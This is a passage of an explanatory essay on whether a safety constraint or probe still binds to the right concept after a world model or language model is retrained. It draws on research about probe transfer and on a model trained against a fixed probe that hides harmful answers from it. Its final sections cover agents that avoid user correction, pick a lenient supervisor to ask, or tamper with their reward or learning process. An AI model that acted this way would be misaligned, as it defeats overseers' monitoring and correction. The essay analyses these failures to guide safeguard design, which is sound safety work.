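The angle between the two differences is about 37°, since its cosine is $4/5$. But $w \cdot D$ is 2 in both models, so the average scores are as far apart as before. In the successor, part of the difference has moved from the second activation to the third, and the probe gives zero weight to both.

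In a less favourable case, $D$ starts out parallel to $w$ and turns away from it by an angle $\theta$. If the spread of the scores stays the same, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the groups, which is 82% at 35°. Even this costs little AUC. For two bell-shaped groups of scores whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

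where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Reducing $d$ from 2 to 1.64 lowers the AUC from about 0.92 to about 0.88.

The probes that Tsatsos carried to the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% that this calculation predicts from the measured angles. He thinks some of the rotation is in directions that the probe doesn't use, as in the made-up model. This finding is tentative and based on four models, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

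### Scores that keep their order and verdicts that change

AUC measures only whether the scores are in the right order. A constraint also needs a threshold, and a revision can move every score past the threshold without changing their order.

This may have happened on the OR-Bench prompts. When Tsatsos used a threshold of zero, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, even though their AUC on OR-Bench had changed by at most 0.042. A warehouse robot with this fault would reject more harmless plans after retraining. If the scores moved the other way, the robot would accept more violations, and the AUC might not drop.

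The false alarms also make it unclear what the probes refer to. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the prompt text alone, with no access to the model. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, where the margin for Llama was too small to be sure of. He concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Carrying a probe to a new model can't correct this, because a probe that detects whether a prompt sounds harmful may transfer perfectly. The same is true of a constraint that tracks whether something looks intact to the supervisor.

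### Old features, new uses

Some other properties survive instruction tuning less reliably. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained probes on base models to predict the base model's answer from a neutral sentence about the occupation. They then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when prompts got around their refusals.

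For many questions, these probes predicted the answers about as well as probes trained on the instruction-tuned model. They did much worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases, a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model also did poorly, so the property may never have been easy for a probe to detect. Where transfer worked, tuning had stopped the model from giving the answer openly but had left the information in roughly the same place.

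Researchers have also transferred whole collections of features between models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of chat models. This worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, apart from a few activations of unusual size. It failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during tuning. Updating the Mistral dictionary for the chat model took 5 million tokens, while training one from scratch took 800 million.

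A dictionary of features can still describe a new model that uses those features differently. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models in *Feature Drift*. Dictionaries from the base models left 7–8% more of the variation unexplained when applied to chat models on chat data, and most of that increase came from the change in data rather than the change in model. But on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

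Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. In each version, they picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. When they removed a direction built from the chat model's 64 features, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. It fell only to about 70% when they removed a direction built from the base model's features. If an engineer had bound a prohibition to the base model's features and kept that list for the chat model, most of the monitored features would have been the wrong ones.

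These results are compatible with those of Tsatsos. A base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a probe for that distinction can carry over to the tuned model. Tuning largely adds the behaviour of refusing requests, so a probe trained on the base model has less of it to learn from. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a *crosscoder*, which learns one shared dictionary for both models, to separate old concepts from new ones. Earlier crosscoder studies had found concepts with no counterpart in the base model, though the method can produce artefacts.

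The training method also affects where a model represents refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers with written reasoning, and by learning to prefer better answers to worse ones. Each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, training with written reasoning produced the most distinct direction. Nguyen and colleagues compared angles but didn't test one version's probe on another, so an old probe might still have worked, as the probes for harm did. Even so, two successors of the same model can evidently need different bindings for the same word.

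### Training against a fixed probe

DeepSeek's training did not use the probes that Tsatsos later fitted, but a developer can use a probe's output in training by penalising a model whenever the probe flags it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen did this with two language models that complied with harmful requests. They fitted a probe to tell harmful answers from benign ones, then trained each model to produce answers that the probe scored as benign.

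With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 throughout on a separate measure of harmfulness that ran from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and benign answers had moved together, so both were now on the benign side of the probe's boundary.

In an invented example, harmful answers score $+2$ on average and benign ones $-2$. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become $-1$ and $-5$. The average harmful answer now counts as benign, but the answers keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A test that reported only the old probe's AUC would miss this failure.

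The models still distinguished the two kinds of answer. After they were trained against the fixed probe, a newly fitted linear probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. In other training runs, the researchers used the same labelled examples to refit the probes during training, and harmful answers became much less common. The weights of the refitted probes turned by up to about 90° from the original ones. The labelled examples therefore remained useful for fitting probes long after the original weights had stopped working.

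It is less clear how well the fresh probes recovered harmfulness itself. One of the retrained models answered a dangerous request with a dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but we would expect the same result from a probe that responds partly to alarming words.

The warehouse company could create the same pressure by accident if it rewards fast deliveries, deducts points for each plan that the constraint rejects, and lets training adjust the encoder. Training can avoid the deductions either by producing plans that leave the switch alone or by shifting the latents until the constraint stops rejecting plans that damage the switch. The second change might be smaller, and it keeps the fast routes available. Ordinary retraining on new recordings could also shift the latents,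 but it has no particular tendency to shift them past the constraint's threshold.

### Why the size of a change says little

An old constraint may not still work just because a model has changed only a little. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption, that a language model stays safe as long as its internal representations stay close to the original ones. They trained a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its representations could move. Between steps 120 and 480, this distance stayed at about 35, but the share of responses that a separate classifier judged harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless tasks moved the representations further than this harmful training did.

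Distance between the models' weights was no better at indicating harmful behavior. In another run, it went from 0.90 to 0.88 while harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training produced distances above 2. A threshold on either distance would have flagged the harmless model first.

Lu and colleagues measured how the models answered, not whether a probe still worked, but the geometry of a probe suggests a similar conclusion. If a revision moves an activation by $\delta$, the score changes by

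$$w \cdot \delta = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the movement and the probe's weights. A large movement at right angles to $w$ changes nothing, while a small one along $w$ can change a verdict. A network with 4,096 activations has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $w$, so there is plenty of room for harmless movement.

These experiments deliberately kept the changes small, so they don't rule out that size sometimes matters. A very large change can be a sign that a constraint may no longer work, as it would have been for Gemma v1 2B, where the dictionary failed. But a small change is only weak evidence that the constraint still works, particularly if training put optimization pressure on the property it depends on.

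### Models trained from scratch

Every successor discussed so far began with the old model's weights. A model trained from scratch begins with random ones, so there is no reason to expect the number at position 17 to represent what it did before. Tsatsos reports that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed this in 2024 with models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that revealed the trigger in one model also worked in models with different hidden goals if they shared the same base model, but not in models built on a different one.

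The information may still be there in another arrangement, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that in one idealised case the arrangement is simple. A language model turns its final activations $h$ into scores for every possible next token by multiplying them by a matrix $W$. Let a second model have final activations $h'$, the same number of them, and a matrix $W'$. If the two models give identical scores for every input, then

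$$W h = W' h'.$$

Lee and Kondor assume that neither matrix discards any direction and that the activations between them use every direction available. Someone who knows the scores can then solve for $h'$, and since the scores are a linear function of $h$, so is $h'$. If the models also add a constant to each score, the relation can include a constant shift:

$$h' = M h + t.$$

Inverting this map gives a probe for the second model that returns the same score as the old probe for every input. This map is much easier to find than the relabelling of latents that kept a world model's predictions unchanged, because it has to be linear apart from the shift, while the relabelling could be any one-to-one function. With 4,096 activations, 4,097 sufficiently varied texts would determine $M$ and $t$ exactly if there were no noise, and nobody would have to label the texts as harmful or harmless.

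Real successor models don't give identical scores, and developers usually replace a model because they want different outputs. Lee and Kondor have a version of the theorem for models that roughly agree. Its error depends on how close the matrix comes to discarding a direction. The result also covers only the final layer, while the probes that Tsatsos tested mostly read earlier ones.

Engineers therefore have to fit a map and test it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that maps of this simple form could carry features between language models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models learn very similar representations. Lee and Kondor moved probes for unsafe content from a Qwen model to a Mistral model, trained by a different company, without using any labels from the Mistral model.

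Lee and Kondor's method matches only the directions that a given collection of probes can read, so the collection must cover the property of interest. If an engineer built the map from probes for violence, fraud and insults, it might leave out whatever distinguishes an authorised repair from an unauthorised one. The method is designed to reveal such gaps, which is an advantage over a map that always returns an answer.

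In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of the world. If this is right, a new world model will often contain a recognisable counterpart of an old latent, which would make fitted maps more promising. But two models can be very similar overall and still represent something as rare as a welded contact differently.

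### Comparing the revisions

| Revision | The old probe or direction, unchanged | A new or translated one |
|---|---|---|
| Light reinforcement learning on the old model | AUC changed by at most 0.002 in a preliminary run by Tsatsos | Not tested |
| Instruction tuning | Probes for harm kept their AUC; probes for refused answers transferred only sometimes | New probes for harm did slightly better |
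| Distillation | Probes for harm kept their AUC but raised more false alarms at the old threshold | New probes for harm did slightly better |
| Training against a fixed probe | Stopped flagging harmful answers | A fresh probe separated the answers about as well as before |
| Replacement by a model with a different base | A direction for detecting a hidden trigger failed | Lee and Kondor transferred probes for unsafe content with a fitted map |

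The first row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because the training had barely changed those models. The other rows cover different properties as well as different revisions, so the table can't rank the revisions precisely. Still, how much the model changed seems to matter less than whether the successor started from the old weights and whether training penalised what the probe read.

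The warehouse company therefore has some control over whether the old constraint still works. If it continues training the old world model on new recordings, the constraint may well still rank plans roughly correctly, and its threshold is the part most likely to be wrong. If it starts again from random weights, the constraint is meaningless until someone fits a map between the two models or trains a new classifier. If the training penalised rejected plans, fewer rejections are no evidence that the robot has become safer.

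An experiment closer to the case of tampering would copy the design of XSTest. A researcher could write pairs of prompts that describe the same repair in the same words, except that the work order is valid in one and expired an hour earlier in the other. She could train a probe on the old model to tell the two versions apart, then apply it to the successor models.

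## Checks, defaults and questions that keep a prohibition attached

The warehouse company will retrain its robot whether or not anyone runs that experiment. Its engineers can still test the constraint after each revision and decide in advance what the robot should do when a term in the rule no longer matches anything in the model.

### Re-running the binding on stored cases

After each retraining, the engineers can refit the constraint on the labelled images they kept, then check whether it accepts and rejects the same plans as before on a fixed set of cases. This detects a variable that has moved, frozen or disappeared, provided the set includes violations. In the invented example, ordinary deliveries would probably not reveal the frozen variable, but one stored case of a pallet on the cable would, because the old constraint rejects the plan and the new one accepts it.

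Arbital suggests that programmers could instead inspect the model themselves after each change of ontology, if they can read the updates fast enough or if routine updates leave some levels of the model intact. There is little evidence yet on how well automatic re-running works after such changes. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026) describes software that turns a written ontology into the tools a language-model agent may use, but leaves changing the ontology and re-running the process to future work.

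Suppose the new constraint agrees with the old one on all 500 stored cases. If the engineers drew those cases at random from the robot's past work, they can be 95% confident that the verdict has changed in fewer than about 0.6% of such cases. Even an error rate that low matters, because a planner doesn't choose plans at random. If the new constraint wrongly accepts 0.3% of plans, it has a 22% chance of passing the test. A planner that samples 1,000 independent plans per delivery will then find at least one of these bad plans in about 95% of deliveries, and it will choose that plan if driving over the cable is quicker.

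Adding more cases won't distinguish the housing from the circuit if the two are always in the same condition. The engineers need cases in which each variable added by the revised model changes on its own, such as a broken circuit behind an intact housing. If a verdict changes, someone has to press the switch to check whether the change is a fault, because the new model may have detected a crushed cable that the old one missed.

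### Several bindings at once

The engineers could also bind "switch" in several ways and stop the robot if any two bindings give different results. One constraint might use labelled images, another a description of the circuit, and a third the results of the weekly button test. This can catch a split while the robot is working. If a pallet crushes the cable behind a rack, the constraint that tracks the housing is still satisfied but the one that tracks the circuit is violated, so the robot stops.

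Suppose each of three bindings misses 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss only one violation in 8,000. But if they share an encoder that drops the relevant detail in 2% of violations, all three miss at least that 2%. False alarms also add up, as they did with several candidate rules. If each binding independently flags 2% of harmless plans, the robot stops for about 6% of them.

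Experiments on *ensembles*, sets of predictors trained to do the same job, show how hard independence is to achieve. Engineers often treat disagreement between the predictors as a sign that a prediction is unreliable. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five predictors on the latents of a single world model. They found that long imagined sequences could drift towards familiar parts of the latent space, where the predictors agreed even as the sequences moved further from what would really have happened.

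*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested in a driving simulator whether ensemble disagreement could identify obstacles in imagined futures. The AUC was 0.52 one step ahead and 0.51 fifteen steps ahead, about the same as guessing. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement tracked prediction error reasonably well near the behaviour in the training data (correlation 0.678), but the result for random behaviour was inconclusive (0.027). Disagreement is therefore least informative in the unfamiliar situations where a warning matters most.

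A real observation can expose an error that the bindings share. In *IMPLY*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) had a version of V-JEPA 2 predict how far an object would slide when a puck hit it at five different speeds. Each prediction implies something about the object's mass and friction, so they could check whether all five were consistent with a single object. They gave the model recordings of two earlier pushes, of either the same object or a different one.

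With the right recordings, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth. With another object's recordings, the correlation was 0.05, but the five predictions were just as consistent with one another. The right recordings gave the more consistent predictions for 52% of 300 objects. When Mehta and Baviskar also required the object to fit its own two real pushes, the right recordings were favoured for 73%. The method needs an accurate simulator, and they tested it on only one trained model.

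In the warehouse, the equivalent of a real push is pressing the button. Three bindings that all track the red housing will keep agreeing with each other indefinitely, but if a press fails to stop the motors, that contradicts all three. The robot can't press a button in a planned future, so this test only shows whether the bindings are right about the switch as it is now.

### Treating an unresolved term as forbidden

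If the revised model has no counterpart for "switch", the software can count every plan as a violation until someone supplies one. This catches a removed variable, and it also catches a failed search for a description. A broader version forbids any situation the model seems unsure about. Seo and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using the score

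$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary classifier's score, $u$ measures disagreement within an ensemble, $\varepsilon$ is the most disagreement the filter allows, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The combined score falls below zero if the state breaks the rule or if the model's uncertainty is too high. Seo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ so that most familiar transitions would pass.

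Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack without dropping the top one. The new filter had a failure rate of 20%, compared with 30% for a filter that recognised only known failures. Safe completions rose from 68% to 72%, but the new filter overrode 37.7% of actions instead of 7.2%, and unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. They warn that a model can still be wrong in situations that count as familiar.

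This default doesn't help with a frozen variable, which still has a definite value. It also assumes the robot can do something safe when it must reject every plan. Even stopping, which usually seems safe, could leave a pallet on the cable or the robot in front of a fire door.

A more general agent might not stop at all. According to the reply to Armstrong's typology, an agent whose preferences have become incoherent has no particular reason to want anything, including a controlled shutdown. Designers have to build in the shutdown beforehand and make sure that "shut down quietly and harmlessly" doesn't become a goal of making the whole world as quiet and harmless as possible.

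The robot's built-in shutdown could be a timer in the motor controller that cuts the power unless the planning software confirms every few seconds that each term in the rule still has a match. The robot wouldn't need to prefer stopping, because the timer would cut the power without any decision by the planner. But the timer would also leave the power on if a term were matched to the wrong thing.

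### Keeping the rule in its original ontology

Another approach lets the robot plan with whatever model predicts best but evaluate the prohibition only in the ontology it had when the engineers wrote the prohibition. In a less strict version, the robot may move the prohibition into a new ontology once it finds a mapping under which the old and new ontologies give the same answers. Until then, the prohibition stays in the old one.

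People may have a similar problem. Arbital suggests that our desires evolved to respond to particular mental representations, such as those of other people, and don't respond automatically when we picture someone as a collection of atoms. Someone who hears that only atoms exist may feel that nothing matters, because they can't find what they value in the new description.

For the robot, let $q$ be the map from the new model's states to the old model's. The verdict on a new state is $c(q(z))$, with the old constraint $c$ unchanged. Suppose $c$ forbids at least one old state, $z_{\text{bad}}$, and allows at least one other, $z_{\text{ok}}$. Now choose any set of new states to forbid, however absurd. The map

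$$q(z) = \begin{cases} z_{\text{bad}} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the set} \\ z_{\text{ok}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

produces exactly those verdicts. So keeping $c$ fixed guarantees nothing by itself. Everything depends on what makes $q$ a good map, which is the problem that de Blanc's matching was meant to solve.

The engineers could avoid a learned map by keeping the old encoder. If the new model can turn its predictions back into images, they can run those images through the old encoder and apply the old constraint to the result. The old encoder isn't retrained, so its variables can't freeze or move, and this check catches many of the routine failures. However, it covers only things that appear in the predicted images and that the old model could represent, which might not include wireless stop buttons.

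Companies also have to keep different ontologies consistent with each other. The University of York points out that engineers often use different models and abstractions to set requirements, analyse hazards and monitor a working system. Keeping these consistent gets harder as AI systems become more adaptive. If the hazard analysis describes "the emergency stop circuit" and the old constraint refers to "the switch", somebody has to maintain the mapping between those terms too.

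### Asking the supervisor

When a revision splits a term, the robot can describe the ambiguous case and ask what the rule means. Arbital recommends this over averaging the possible interpretations as if one of them were the true one. The robot needn't ask whether the switch includes its paint if no plan affects the paint.

Asking works well for the loose contact that nobody has reported, because the people who wrote the rule have to decide whether the robot may tighten it. It works badly for the cable behind the rack, because the supervisor can't see the damage. If the robot asks her whether the switch still works, she may only give another "looks intact" label. Asking also can't catch a silent failure, because the robot has no reason to ask about a variable that has a definite value.

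Asking a supervisor what a revised term means leads to a regress when the term is "supervisor" itself. In Arbital's version, an AI's instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the AI finds only quantum fields. It should ask its programmers what to do, but it no longer knows what counts as a programmer. In the warehouse, the robot might need to ask whether "supervisor" means the person with the title or the person who currently gives the orders. If it asks the dismissed supervisor, she may say that she is still in charge, and the robot can't tell whether her answer counts until it knows what "supervisor" means.

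The engineers could stop the regress by defining the supervisor as whoever answers at a particular terminal. That definition refers to an input, so it survives a change in the robot's model of people. But anyone who reaches the terminal becomes the supervisor, and replacing the terminal breaks the rule. Arbital notes that a definition general enough to cover new equipment may bring the original problem back.

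A cryptographic key would be a reasonable compromise. The robot accepts answers signed with the key, and the company decides who holds it. Who "supervisor" refers to then depends on the company's procedures instead of the robot's latents. On the Friday of the dismissal, the robot obeys the right person only if someone has already transferred the key.

### A margin that widens when predictions fail

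Engineers can also make the filter more cautious whenever the world model is wrong. John Cao and Somil Bansal built such a filter in *When World Models Lie*. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$. The encoder then infers the actual latent state $z_t$ from a new camera image. The prediction error is the distance between them, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $q_{t+1}$ around the next prediction. It then replaces the usual value, which estimates how safe the robot can remain from the predicted state, with the lowest value inside that radius:

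$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

The cap $q_{\max}$ limits how far the filter looks, since distant latents may not correspond to anything physically possible.

To set the radius, the filter aims for a target share $\alpha$ of errors to fall outside it. The working value of this share changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

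where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was outside the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Starting from 0.20, one error outside the radius lowers the working value to 0.16, so the next radius has to cover 84% of the recorded errors instead of 80%. An error inside the radius raises the value to 0.21, which lets the radius shrink a little.

In a test of the filter, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle. Part of the floor was slippery and made the car 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply when the car reached the slippery part, and the filter steered it away in time. Seo and colleagues' filter let the car crash because the models in its ensemble kept making the same wrong prediction.

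The adaptive filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also failed. In its developers' tests, it had done better than a fixed threshold, though with only a soft guarantee of safety. It adjusts its threshold by comparing the learned safety estimates with one another, and those estimates can agree even when the underlying model is wrong.

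In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws with different filters, for 480 runs in total. When they delayed the images by ten steps (two-thirds of a second), the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

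These results are more persuasive than the accompanying guarantee. With the hardware settings, the theorem limits the share of steps with errors outside the radius to 45% plus $17/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. This holds with probability at least 75% if the new run resembles the calibration runs. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is about 56%. The theorem also concerns distances between latents, not broken rules. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

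A wider margin would help the warehouse robot after a revision that made its model worse at predicting how pallets slide, but not in the example of the shortcut over the cable. There the revised model predicts better than the old one, so the margin would shrink even though the constraint reads a dead variable.

The filter can also miss errors made by the encoder. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the term "perceptual hallucination" for errors that are already present when the model reconstructs an image, before it predicts anything. If the encoder always leaves out the switch's small lamp, the predicted and inferred latents can match perfectly even though neither represents the lamp.

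### What the agent gains from a permissive reading

All these safeguards assume that the robot doesn't influence rebinding. But if its plans can affect how a rule is rebound, and its model represents this, the planner may favour actions that lead to a more permissive rule. Suppose "tampering" has split, and the permissive reading would let the robot take shortcuts that save 600 seconds a week. The shift manager has a 90% chance of choosing that reading, and the safety engineer has a 10% chance. Asking the manager would save 540 seconds a week on average, compared with 60 for asking the engineer, so a planner that counts only delivery time will ask the manager.

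*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it. It calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change what the agent learns on average. The choice between the manager and the engineer makes the robot's process riggable.

They demonstrated a related failure in a small grid world. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career was medicine. Each move subtracted 0.1 from its score. The agent could ask either parent which career was right, and in one version it knew that both would say medicine. But until it asked, its program gave each career equal weight. The agent therefore avoided asking and took the money, which gave it an apparent value of $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ but a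 value of $-0.1$ by the parents' standard.

If the warehouse robot had to treat unresolved terms as forbidden, it would gain nothing by staying uncertain, because it couldn't use a doubtful shortcut until it had asked. It would still benefit from choosing a lenient person to ask, or from wording the question to get a lenient answer.

Making the average outcome independent of the agent's behaviour isn't enough either. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, the reward is for a white win half the time and a black win half the time, so the process isn't riggable by their definition. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is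 easier than winning.

### Making the meaning a historical fact

Arbital calls for an analysis showing that an agent has no motive to arrange the world so that its goals get identified in a particular way. It also calls for the agent to treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its future decisions can't affect. What counts as tampering would then be like the date the company installed the switch. The robot might be unsure of it and investigate, but it couldn't change the answer.

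Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process with this property *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent only learns facts about its environment. In their example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. If the agent is told to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

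A warehouse rule could work like the old envelope by referring to the safety committee's minutes of 1 March. This meets Arbital's requirement, but the minutes may not cover the loose contact. The third instruction can cover new cases because it refers to what the supervisor would have decided if the robot had stayed parked. The robot would then have to predict her decision, and it might learn to predict what she would say when a fault was hidden from her.

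*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simpler option, in which an agent judges all its future actions by its present goal and plans as if that goal will never change. The paper's example is an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a program that mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent passes her. An ordinary reward-seeking agent would change the program to reward both rocks and diamonds. An agent that judged actions by its present goal but anticipated the correction would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignored possible changes would neither change the program nor avoid the user, so she would correct the program and the agent would end up collecting diamonds.

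The robot could similarly judge every step of a plan by its current constraint and ignore the possibility of a new reading. It would then gain nothing by steering the supervisor's answer, assuming the constraint's settings don't affect anything else the robot is trying to achieve. The robot might also start jobs that it would have to undo under a later reading.

An agent that tries to learn the intended goal plans ahead for corrections, but according to the same paper, it may press the user too hard for information or ignore a real correction because it judges it uninformative. An agent that follows the "if nobody had switched it on" rule may also ignore a correction that the user made only because of something the agent did. For example, the supervisor might tighten the prohibition after watching the robot drive over a cable. If she wouldn't have tightened it with the robot parked, the robot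 has no reason to adopt the change.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. They also acknowledge that words such as "asking" and "parent" still need definitions, so the historical fact has to be stated in terms that themselves refer to something. The company could reduce the robot's influence by switching it off while people rebind the rule. But if the new world model is trained on the robot's recordings, the routes it chose will still have affected which faults were recorded.
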